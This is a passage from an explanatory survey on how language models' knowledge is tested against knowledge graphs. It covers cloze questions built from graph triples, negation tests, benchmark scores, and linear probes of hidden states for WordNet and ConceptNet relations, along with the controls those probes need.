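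Human checking catches more errors. Getting three judgements on each of 2,000 test pairs would cost about $250 in wages, at ten seconds per judgement and the average of $15 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid. Checking a random 200 of the unlinked pairs would cost less and would give an estimate of ε. If 10 of the 200 turned out to be related, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The tester could then correct the overall score, but wouldn't know which of the unchecked labels were wrong. Checking doesn't remove every bias, because judges can share a prejudice or a gap in knowledge.

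Removing prejudiced links can also have a drawback. Mehrabi and colleagues filtered ConceptNet with their classifiers and retrained a model that generates new triples. The retrained model produced less biased triples, but people rated their quality lower.

Linking each node to a particular sense would remove the ambiguity, but this is slow because, as Speer points out, dictionaries and databases divide words into senses differently and have no agreed way to match them up. A tester could instead keep only the links that already have a sense label. That would remove most of the volunteers' statements and leave mostly material from dictionaries and WordNet, so it would be simpler to use WordNet itself.

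### Choosing between ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata

WordNet is the better ground truth for categories. It separates the two meanings of "bank", and its hypernym links should hold without exception, since every beagle is a dog. Open English Wordnet (2025), which continues WordNet, released an edition in December 2025 that moved proper nouns to a separate resource, so a tester who needs names would need the edition that adds them back.

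| | ConceptNet | WordNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a node stands for | A word or phrase, often with several meanings | One sense of a word | One identified entity |
| Exceptions to its links | Common | Rare for hypernyms | Rare, but facts can go out of date |
| What a missing link may mean | Nobody entered the fact | The editors left out a category, or the graph has no such relation | Nobody entered the fact |
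| How bias can enter | Volunteers' opinions, dictionary slurs, uneven languages | The editors' choice of senses and categories | Uneven coverage of people and places |
| Upkeep | Last release in 2020 | New edition in December 2025 | Volunteers keep editing it |
| Best suited to | Parts, uses and abilities of everyday things | Categories | Facts about named individuals |

The 7.5% rejection rate applies only to ConceptNet, and the other two graphs need their own checks. Agreement between graphs is not always independent evidence, because ConceptNet imported many of its links from WordNet. If both contain (dog, IsA, animal), the link in ConceptNet may have come from WordNet.

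Wikidata is better than ConceptNet for tests that need wrong answers, because some of its relations normally have a single correct object. If the graph gives Paris as the capital of France, Lyon is a safe wrong answer. ConceptNet's everyday relations seldom allow this, because a dog has many parts and a knife has many uses.

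## What do a model's answers to questions built from the graph show?

The simplest way to test a language model against a knowledge graph is to turn triples into questions and count the correct answers. Current models answer most everyday questions built from ConceptNet correctly. They do badly on some other graph-based tests, and their scores depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions and which answers the tester accepts.

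### From a triple to a score

Suppose the triple is (raven, CapableOf, fly). The tester:

1. chooses a template for the relation, such as "[subject] can [object]"
2. fills in the subject and hides the object, which gives "Ravens can ___"
3. ranks the words in a fixed list by the probability the model gives each one of filling the blank
4. gives the model a point if the hidden word comes first.

Researchers call this cloze prompting. The usual score is precision at one:

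P@1 = (1/N) Σ 1[rank(o_i) = 1]

Here N is the number of triples, o_i is the hidden object of triple i, and the bracket equals 1 if that object ranks first and 0 otherwise.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) popularized the method in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* with LAMA, a test they ran on six models. They wrote templates for the Wikidata facts. For each ConceptNet fact, they took a volunteer's sentence that contained both the subject and the object, and hid the object. They kept only objects that were a single token. They ranked about 21,000 words for each blank, computed a score for each relation, and averaged the scores over relations.

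| Source of the facts | Facts | Relations | P@1 of the commonest answers (%) | P@1 of BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| Wikidata | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 32.3 |

BERT-large scored highest of the six models on ConceptNet. The smaller BERT scored 15.6%, and none of the other four scored above 6.2%. Petroni and colleagues warned that a good score doesn't show that BERT answers for the right reasons, because it could have learned which words tend to occur together.

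A tester can also give a chat model the complete triple as a statement and ask whether it is true, as *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

### Wording and guesswork

Petroni and colleagues found that changing the template could raise or lower a model's score on the same facts. They argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model, since a better template might bring out more.

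Later tests reduce the dependence on a single wording. *BEAR* (2024), which uses Wikidata, ranks complete answers, which can be longer than one token, so it also works with GPT-style models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) extended BEAR to five phrasings per relation to check whether a model's answers agree across them. Small models still scored about 20% (21.5% for GPT-2 large and 22.0% for ModernBERT-large).

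The lower-bound argument fails if a model can get points by guessing. One way to guess is to always give the relation's most common answer. In the table, this method scores 22.0% on Wikidata, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score. For Wikidata relations in which both subjects and objects can have several partners, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the most common answers 22.0%, so the model had hardly any advantage. On ConceptNet the method scores only 4.8%, so it can't explain most of BERT-large's 19.2%.

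A model can also guess an answer from a name. BERT-large's predictions for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but anyone who recognises an Italian name could have produced that list. A 2021 review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, cites experiments in which BERT guessed from surface clues like these. Testers can remove questions whose answers can be guessed from a name, but that doesn't help with ordinary words, where a model can guess from which words often appear in the same sentence, such as "raven" and "fly".

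Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, avoid this problem by replacing each word with its WordNet definition and discarding any pair in which a definition contains the word it defines. The model never sees the two words together, so it can't rely directly on how often they occur together.

### A statement and its negation

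Kassner and Schütze (2019) raised the best-known objection to LAMA in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They negated each template and found that models completed "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with nearly the same words. For ConceptNet, they used only sentences that were easy to negate. In a second experiment, they put a misleading word before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and models often filled the blank with that word.

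If a model completes both sentences with "fly", its correct answer to the first is only weak evidence that it has learned what birds can do. The 2021 review counters that extra training made models much more robust to such changes. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 in which larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless developers had also trained them to follow instructions. Even then, further training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

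Recent models still make a version of this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across six sets of questions, when a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. On PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 45% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 34% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

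People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a slip. A fairer test of a concept is a pair of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog is an animal and whether a dog is not an animal. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) builds such pairs from triples about places and gives credit only when both answers are right:

Consistency = (1/N) Σ Acc(q) · Acc(q̄)

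Here q is a question, q̄ is its negation, and Acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers yes to every question gets half of them right but has a consistency of zero.

### Several right answers

If the tester hides "tail" in "A dog has a tail", a model that answers "fur" is correct but is marked wrong. Petroni and colleagues partly solved this by removing any other answers listed in their data before ranking. A good answer missing from the data still counts as an error, which is the open-world problem again. For "A pond is for ___", for example, the LAMA answer is "fish", but BERT-large ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" higher.

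Different forms of one word cause the same trouble. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" and ranked the expected "dog" third. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, point out that synonyms compete with one another. Suppose a model gives "friend" a probability of 25%, "mother" 20% and "mom" 18%. "Friend" comes first, although the model gives 38% to words for a mother. A tester could add up the probabilities of all the words in a set C that express the same concept:

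P(C) = Σ P(w), summed over the words w in C

Deciding which words belong in C is difficult because it depends on the sentence. "Snow" and "blizzard" are interchangeable in a sentence about why someone missed a flight, but not in one about what goes in a snow cone.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems by fixing the options. Someone still has to decide which option is right, and people disagree even about everyday facts. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) cites audits of commonsense tests in which new judges contradicted up to a quarter of the labels. The paper suggests comparing models with a population instead of an answer key, and reports ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people. Only 89% of those who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" agreed with it.

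Another option is to have the model list whatever triples it can instead of answering questions. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's lists had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.21 under one of the prompts. That recall is hard to interpret, because a model can leave out a fact that it would give correctly if asked.

### COPEN: similarity, properties and context

LAMA asks for one fact at a time. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, tried to test concepts more directly, with about 24,000 questions on 393 concepts. They took the concepts from Wikidata and from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and set three tasks:

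- Similarity: given Inter Milan, choose the entity of the same kind from 21 candidates. The answer is Pohang Steelers, another football club, and not the city of Milan.
- Properties: judge whether a statement such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" is true.
- Context: given "Dolly is running on the grassland", choose among horse, mammal and animal. The expected answer is "animal", because the sentence doesn't support anything narrower.

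The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, among six small models. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model on example questions, so accuracy after fine-tuning reflects what a model can learn as well as what it already knew.

| Task | Chance | Without training | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4.8 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 79.5 |
| Properties | 50.0 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 91.4 |
| Context | 27.7 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 85.6 |

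In the property task, most of the models' errors after fine-tuning came from accepting a false statement, such as "Monuments are used for decoration". BERT made this error more often when a Wikipedia article contained many of the statement's words. In the context task, between 59% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were the same as the model would have given without the context sentence. The models were better at telling an animal from a country than a mammal from a bird.

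Some of the gap comes from the test's design. The researchers removed similarity questions that word co-occurrence could easily solve, which makes the test cleaner but lowers the scores. The context task also penalises true answers. If Dolly is a horse, "mammal" is correct and is marked wrong only because the sentence doesn't establish it.

The largest model that Peng and colleagues tested had 11 billion parameters and still performed well below people. These results are from 2022 and provide little evidence about the models people use now.

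### How current models score

CommonsenseQA, the ConceptNet-based test on which Raman and colleagues' model got 57.2% in 2020, has five options per question, so guessing gets 20%. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, gave 200 of the questions to recent models, with these results in percent:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 86.5 | not tested |
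| GPT-6 Luna | 86.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0 | 78.5 |

With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points, so the test can't rank the top models. Their scores may also be close to the test's ceiling. If even a tenth of the labels are doubtful, errors in the answer key could account for most of the answers marked wrong for a model at 90%.

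This has already happened with WordNet. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can pick the sense in which a text uses a word. After lexicographers corrected the labels, the leading models chose the right broad sense 98.6% to 98.7% of the time. The corrections alone raised scores by about 4 points on broad senses and up to 10 on WordNet's finer ones. When models are this accurate, their scores reflect errors in the answer key as much as the models' own ability.

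Cao and colleagues tested models with definitions instead of words and got very different results. They showed 17 models the definitions of two WordNet senses and asked how the senses were related. They then asked again with the definitions swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. No model averaged above 0.5 across the three relations.

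The scores behind that average varied widely by relation. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.48, scoring 0.72 on both opposites and hypernyms but 0.01 on wholes and parts. A simple classifier trained on the definitions scored 0.31 on wholes and parts, so a lack of information in the definitions doesn't explain the model's low score. Describing the relations in plain words instead of technical terms made no significant difference.

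But the models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first, and Duan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps. Cao and colleagues also have no human score for comparison. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which people also had trouble telling such relations apart. The results suggest that a model can do well on familiar words and fail when it has to work out the same kind of relation from descriptions. They don't show that GPT-5.6 Luna is unaware that cars have wheels.

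The same caution applies to older failures with ordinary words. In 2023, Shani and colleagues took 100 everyday things from an existing dataset, looked up their hypernyms (broader categories) and hyponyms (narrower ones) in WordNet, and tested four models on questions such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe. The best model recognised 83% of the hypernyms, and none recognised more than 60% of the hyponyms. People recognised 88% and 96%, respectively. The models included GPT-4, but several generations have followed it.

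### What right answers leave open

If a model gives correct answers about whether dogs are animals across several phrasings, including negated ones, and does so for rare breeds as well as common ones, then guessing and repeating fixed phrases are poor explanations for its answers. The tester can reasonably conclude that the model has reliable access to the fact. A later section covers a further test, which checks whether the model's answers about linked facts are consistent with each other.

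These answers don't show how the model stores the fact. One model might have memorised separately that beagles are animals, that poodles are animals, and so on for every breed. Another might have learned that each breed is a kind of dog and that dogs are animals. Both would give the same answers to every question built from the graph. A tester could tell them apart by inventing a breed, telling each model that it is a kind of dog, and asking whether it is an animal. But this test wouldn't show whether the second model represents "animal" as a single direction in its hidden states or spreads it over many, because its answers would be the same either way.

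The negation study gives a real example of a correct answer that does not show how the model reached it. Yoon and colleagues altered activations inside four open models to examine how a model correctly avoids "Madrid" and answers "Paris". They found that the negation weakened the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened others that favour particular cities, such as Paris. The models did not recall the capital of Spain and then rule it out, which is roughly what people do according to the psychological research the paper cites.

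## Can concepts and relations be read from hidden states?

Concepts and relations can largely be read from hidden states, at least for the categories and word relations in WordNet. In one experiment, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B recognised 98% of pairs of opposites, although none of the words appeared in its training data. It did less well on synonyms and hypernyms. A probe can score highly by using shortcuts instead of detecting a relation, so much of the work in designing one is ruling them out.

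### How to build a probe from a graph

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states show that one word is a hypernym of another. They:

1. sample linked pairs from WordNet, such as "beagle" and "dog"
2. add pairs with no such link, such as "beagle" and "table"
3. divide the pairs so that no word is in both the training set and the test set
4. put the words into sentences, run the model, and save the hidden states at each layer
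5. train a probe on the training pairs
6. score the probe on the test pairs and compare the result with control experiments.

If the researcher does not divide the data by word, the probe can succeed by memorising. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set that contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal). A classifier may learn only that "animal" is usually a hypernym, and then accept any new pair that ends in it. *HyperLex* (2016) reports that people rated the degree to which a plant is a type of animal at 0.13 out of 10. Two models trained on rated word pairs gave it 6.95 and 7.39, close to their scores for "mammal" and "animal".

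Memorising can account for most of a probe's apparent success. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Ravichander and others that probed BERT on 576 WordNet pairs. The probe was over 90% accurate when its training data included the more specific word of each pair. When the training data included neither word, accuracy was less than 60%, close to chance.

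Dividing by word doesn't remove the shortcut completely, because general words may have something in common that a probe can detect in words it has never met. Some probes can't do anything else. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) shows this for a linear classifier that receives two word vectors joined end to end. Its score is

s(x, y) = u · h_x + v · h_y + b

where h_x and h_y are the vectors of the two words, and training sets u, v and b. The two words never interact. If the classifier prefers "animal" to "hammer" as a hypernym of "dog", it must also prefer "animal" to "hammer" as a hypernym of "screen", because the difference between the scores is v · (h_animal − h_hammer) in both cases. One alternative that Cao and colleagues discuss is a bilinear score,

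s(x, y) = h_xᵀ W h_y

where the matrix W lets every entry of one vector interact with every entry of the other.

Harder negatives also help. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) swapped the hypernyms of true pairs to get false ones, such as "apple" with "animal" and "dog" with "fruit". A classifier that had not trained on such pairs accepted up to 100% of them when they reused hypernyms from its training set. When the researchers added 3,200 swapped pairs to the data as negatives, the classifier's overall score fell from 90.7% to 84%, but it mistook only 576 of 6,400 negatives for hypernym pairs. The classifier used older kinds of word statistics, but swapping hypernyms to make negatives does not depend on them.

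### Rebuilding part of WordNet from nine models

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, ran an early version of this recipe on nine models, ranging from word2vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector, to BERT and GPT-2. The sentences came from WordNet's definitions, in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. For each hypernym pair, the researchers added an unrelated concept and formed all six ordered pairs among the three. These include the true pair in reverse, so the probe had to get the direction right. The researchers kept training and test concepts separate. Where possible, they used each concept equally often as the more general and the more specific word, so a probe gained little by learning which words look general.

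The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its F1 score ranged from 0.77 with word2vec to 0.84 with a version of RoBERTa, so word2vec's fixed word vectors already contained most of the information the probe needed.

Aspillaga and colleagues then tried to rebuild part of the graph. They used the probe to score every ordered pair among 46 concepts it had not been trained on, then used an algorithm to find the tree that best joined each concept to its closest parent. They compared the result with WordNet by tree edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one tree into another. BERT came closest with an average distance of 49, still far from a match for a graph of 46 concepts, and word2vec was furthest away with 59. The trees captured the main categories but not the finer relations.

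A probe that scores well on pairs can still produce a poor graph because true links are rare. Forty-six concepts form 2,070 ordered pairs. If 200 of those were true links and the probe correctly classified 82% of both linked and unlinked pairs, it would accept 164 true links and 337 false ones.

Aspillaga and colleagues also tried methods based on linear transformations, which failed to recover WordNet's structure. They concluded that the models don't encode these relations linearly. Later work on a larger model suggests that conclusion was too strong.

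### Four relations in three models

Diera and Scherp successfully used a linear probe with the sentences and five labels described in the first section. Their probe had an easier task than the one used by Aspillaga and colleagues, who took each word's hidden state from its own sentence, so the probe had to compare the two. Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, so the model had already mixed information about them before the probe was applied. Their results therefore concern the information a model computes when it processes two words together. The hidden state of "dog" in a sentence about something else may contain less of this information.

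They drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs, even in a different form. They then put each pair into three sentences. The table shows the share of test sentences that the probe labelled correctly. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average of layers |
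|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponym | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernym | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| No relation | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The improvement with size is large and appears in every row. Scores were highest around the middle layers, but no single layer stood out as the place where a model stores a relation.

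The smaller differences are less reliable. Diera and Scherp describe synonyms as the hardest relation in every model, but hypernyms are harder for Llama when its scores are averaged over layers. The best-layer scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the test sentences. They give a margin of error of about 0.03 for most of these scores, but they calculated it as if the three sentences about each pair were independent. With only 200 test pairs per relation, the true margin could be nearer 0.06, so scores of 0.75 and 0.74 are effectively the same.

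The antonym score may partly reflect spelling. WordNet's opposites include pairs like "happy" and "unhappy", which a probe could recognise from the prefix. The unrelated pairs are random, so a probe may be able to identify many of them from differences in topic.

Diera and Scherp tested whether the probe had learned the direction of a relation by swapping the words in each sentence, so that the correct label changed from hypernym to hyponym or the reverse. On Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on hypernym pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on hyponym pairs, but stayed at 0.91 on unrelated pairs. The smaller models showed similar drops. The hidden states do carry some information about direction, since a probe that detected only relatedness could not have told hypernyms from hyponyms, but this information is less dependable than the scores in the original order suggest.

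They also tested the Llama probe on new wording without retraining it. With the template "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer reached 0.92. With the two words alone, the average was 0.55 and the best layer reached 0.74. The information seems to survive a change of wording in some layers, but a layer picked in advance could give a much worse result.

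### Editing the features behind the probe's answer

Diera and Scherp next asked which SAE features the relations depend on. They trained a linear probe on the features at each layer. For each relation, they picked the features with the largest weights, positive or negative. They used 256 of the 32,768 features for Llama and 296 for each of the smaller models.

In one test they added these features to sentences about unrelated words, and in another they set them to zero in sentences about related words. They measured the effect by the margin

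M = s_target − max(s_other)

which is the target relation's score minus the highest score among the other three relations. They also counted how often the probe's answer changed. The table shows these changes for Llama.

| Relation | Increase in unrelated pairs labelled with the relation after adding its features | Related pairs that lost their correct label after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 79 points | 62% |
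| Hyponym | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernym | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonym | 66 points | 24% |

On GPT-2, adding features changed the count by at most 9 points, and at most 14% of pairs lost their label when features were removed. The effects on Pythia were somewhat larger but unstable.

As a control, Diera and Scherp edited the same number of random features, and the effect was less than a tenth as large. This control is weaker than it sounds, because changing a feature moves a linear probe's score by the feature's weight times the change in its activation. Features chosen for their large weights will usually move the score more than random ones, whatever the model does with them. The experiment is more informative about how concentrated the probe's evidence is. On Llama, editing less than 1% of the features changed most of the probe's answers about unrelated pairs.

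Llama's hypernymy features are easy to add but hard to remove, so Diera and Scherp infer that the model stores hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy more compactly. The figures in the last column, 35% and 41%, support this only modestly. The margin is stronger evidence, because removing the features reduced it by 0.94 standardised units for hyponyms but only 0.18 for hypernyms.

All of these effects are on the probe. A later section takes up whether such edits change what a model writes.

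### Is the knowledge in the model or in the probe?

The main objection to probing is that the probe may learn the task itself. Even if a hidden state only identifies a word, a flexible probe can label that word correctly if the word was in the probe's training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on, using the random labels that the first section mentioned. Each word kept its random label in both training and test sentences. They call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity:

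selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

The experiment used ELMo, an older model, with parts of speech as the real labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was barely better on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means the researcher can't tell whether a probe read the real labels from the hidden states or memorised them.

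Memorising can also distort comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than the second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that linear probes identify the input word most easily in the earliest layers, so high scores from those layers need extra checking.

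*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, since the hidden states help by identifying the word. If the probe alone were responsible, it should succeed whatever hidden states it received.

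A more practical problem for graph-based probes is that random-label controls can't separate good probes from bad ones when all the test words are new. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can learn random labels only for words in its training data. Following the recipe keeps those words out of the test set, so every probe's control score falls to chance. When Aspillaga and colleagues replaced the models' vectors with random ones, their probe also scored at chance, about 50%. This confirmed that no words had leaked from the training set into the test set, but it couldn't show whether the probe used a shortcut that also works on new words, such as recognising general words.

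Shuffling only the training labels is an even weaker control. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in sentences. A language model wrote the sentences, so these concepts don't come from a graph. When they shuffled the training labels and tested on the real ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, which they took as evidence that the probes had not learned the concepts by themselves. But a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on balanced real labels whatever the hidden states contain.

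Two of their other checks are more useful. They compressed the hidden states of Llama-3-8B so that the probe needed only 40 parameters instead of 4,096, and it still detected ambition with at least 75% accuracy in each of the three layers they tried. A probe that small can memorise little. They also probed the average of the word vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed the sentence, and got 87% accuracy. Most of what the probe detected in these short texts was therefore available from the choice of words.

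That kind of baseline is what a relation probe needs too. A researcher can train the same probe on something that shouldn't be enough for the task and see how well it does:

| What the probe receives | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only one word of each pair | The probe recognises typical hypernyms and not the relation |
| Only the words' frequency and length | Surface differences give the labels away |
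| Word vectors from before the first layer | The words themselves carry the information and later layers add little |
| Random vectors | Words have leaked from training into the test |
| Nothing, so it always gives the commonest label | The labels are unbalanced |

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to probe for WordNet categories. They probed the unembedding matrix of the Pythia models, which holds one vector for each token and turns the final hidden state into predictions of the next token. For each of 35 categories, such as animals, they trained a probe to separate members from all other words. As controls, they trained probes on frequency, length and similar facts alone, on random sets of tokens matched for those facts, and on labels shuffled among tokens with similar values. The categories became readable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the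 way through training.

Most words aren't animals, so a probe that always answers "no" would look very accurate. He and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members. If the label is a number, such as a word's depth in the hierarchy, a researcher can use the measure from *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which is

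error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels) / (error on shuffled labels)

Another approach is to identify the input words that drive a probe's decisions. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for relation probes on four models and found that only a small fraction of the probes' errors appeared to come from shortcuts based on particular words. This is mildly reassuring, but a finding about errors doesn't rule out shortcuts that lead to right answers, which are the ones that inflate a probe's score.

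### Using a graph to collect examples of one concept

A graph can also supply examples of a single concept instead of pairs. A linear classifier trained to separate the hidden states of these examples from those of random inputs gives a direction called a concept activation vector. The classifier is in effect a probe with one yes-or-no label. A concept activation region uses a curved boundary for concepts that a flat one can't separate.

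*Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* describes how to collect the examples. A user who types "house" first chooses the building over the television drama or the music genre. They can then move up the graph to "building" or down to "cottage". A program fetches matching sentences from Wikipedia or images from Wikimedia Commons, and uses random ones as negative examples. The paper explains how to do this with WordNet, Wikidata or ConceptNet, but its main experiments use only the first two. Those experiments cover sport, fruit and motor vehicles, with dozens of narrower concepts under each, in two text models (BERT and RoBERTa) and two image models.

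The directions were fairly stable when the researchers changed the negative examples. Across ten random sets of negatives, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.59 and 0.86 in the text models. Changing the positive examples altered the directions much more. In an image model, directions for the same concept from two different photo collections had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35 before fine-tuning. A classifier trained on one collection was still 65% to 85% accurate on the other. Many different directions in a model can therefore identify a concept such as "cat", rather than a single one.

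To compare the models with the graph, the researchers took three narrow concepts at a time, two from the same group and one from another, such as apple, orange and football. They checked which two had the most similar directions. Two fruits or two motor vehicles were the closest pair about 90% of the time, and two sports about 60%. Unrelated pairs were closest about 10% of the time. By chance, any given pair would be closest a third of the time. The researchers suggest that the rate was lower for sports because sport is a much broader category.

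This agrees with the graph, but the example sentences may partly explain why. Wikipedia's sentences about apples and oranges both mention trees, juice and harvests, so the two fruits' directions could be close because the topics are similar. The researchers could test this by adding "orchard", which shares the topic but isn't a fruit.

*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) finds a concept's direction by inverting a linear map between subjects and objects, and reports better results than from training a separate classifier for each concept. The next section explains these maps.

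### Adapting the recipe to ConceptNet

Few researchers have probed activations with ConceptNet itself. Most tests based on it examine only the model's answers, as LAMA did. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019), for example, reports how often BERT ranked the missing word first for each relation. The larger BERT model did so for 28% of Antonym links but only 0.4% of IsA links.

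In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) looked inside the model, but at attention weights rather than hidden states. An attention weight sets how much information one token takes from another, and each of BERT's 144 attention heads computes its own weights. They used 1,147 questions from CommonsenseQA, each built from a ConceptNet link such as (bird, AtLocation, countryside). For each head, they checked whether the attention weight from the answer, "countryside", was larger for "bird" than for any other word in the question.

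The best head did so 46.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for random weights. The best of 144 random heads would score only about 13% by luck, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the average head scored just 12.4%, and a head that gives most weight to the main noun of any question might also score well. Cui and colleagues found that words like "bird" were rarely the ones that appear most often alongside the answer in Wikipedia, which is evidence against simple co-occurrence as the explanation. Their measure shows that BERT connects the two words, but not that it represents the connection as AtLocation.

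A full probing study would need to test the type of link, and ConceptNet makes that harder than WordNet does. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (Becker, Staniek and colleagues, 2019) examined the problems using word2vec vectors instead of a language model's hidden states. It used the 14 most frequent relations in the part of the graph contributed by volunteers.

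The most obvious difficulty is that 61% of the concepts have more than one word. A researcher could average the hidden states over the phrase or use the hidden state of its last token. Phrases also make it harder to divide the data by word, since "play guitar" and "play piano" are different nodes that share a word.

Two concepts can also have several relations at once, which makes the relations harder to classify. ConceptNet links "cat" to "meow" by both Desires and CapableOf. Such overlaps affect about 5% of pairs on average, but 36% of HasFirstSubevent pairs. Relations with more overlap tended to score lower. Becker and colleagues therefore had their classifier give a separate yes or no for each relation, which a probe could also do.

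The choice of negatives matters even more than with WordNet. The second concept in an AtLocation link is nearly always a place, so a probe can succeed by recognising places if the negatives end in random words. Becker and colleagues made half of their negatives by reversing true pairs and the other half by replacing one concept with another from the same relation, which might turn (bird, AtLocation, countryside) into (bird, AtLocation, garage).

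People then have to check the labels. The researchers took 200 linked pairs, picked another relation at random for each, and asked annotators whether it also applied. For 9% of the pairs, the annotators said it did, although ConceptNet had no such link.

With unrelated pairs included, their best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94 for Desires and 0.91 for ReceivesAction, but 0.62 for IsA and 0.26 for HasSubevent. These scores may be too high. The researchers tested on the links with the highest weights in ConceptNet and did not split the data by word, so the classifier could have memorised some typical answers.

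Testing one property at a time instead of pairs could avoid many of these problems. In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) tested properties that people had listed for 638 everyday concepts, such as "is round" and "used for cutting". They averaged each word's hidden states over up to 500 sentences and trained a separate linear probe for each property. GPT-2 captured these properties better than an older kind of network, both just after processing a word and while predicting it.

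ConceptNet could supply the same kind of label. The subjects of (knife, UsedFor, cutting), (scissors, UsedFor, cutting) and similar links would be the positive examples, and other tools would be the negatives. The probe would see one word at a time, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a typical object for the relation. The number of examples would limit this approach. Derby and colleagues left out any property that applied to fewer than five words, and many ConceptNet phrases have fewer than five subjects.

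## Can one linear map per relation take subjects to objects?

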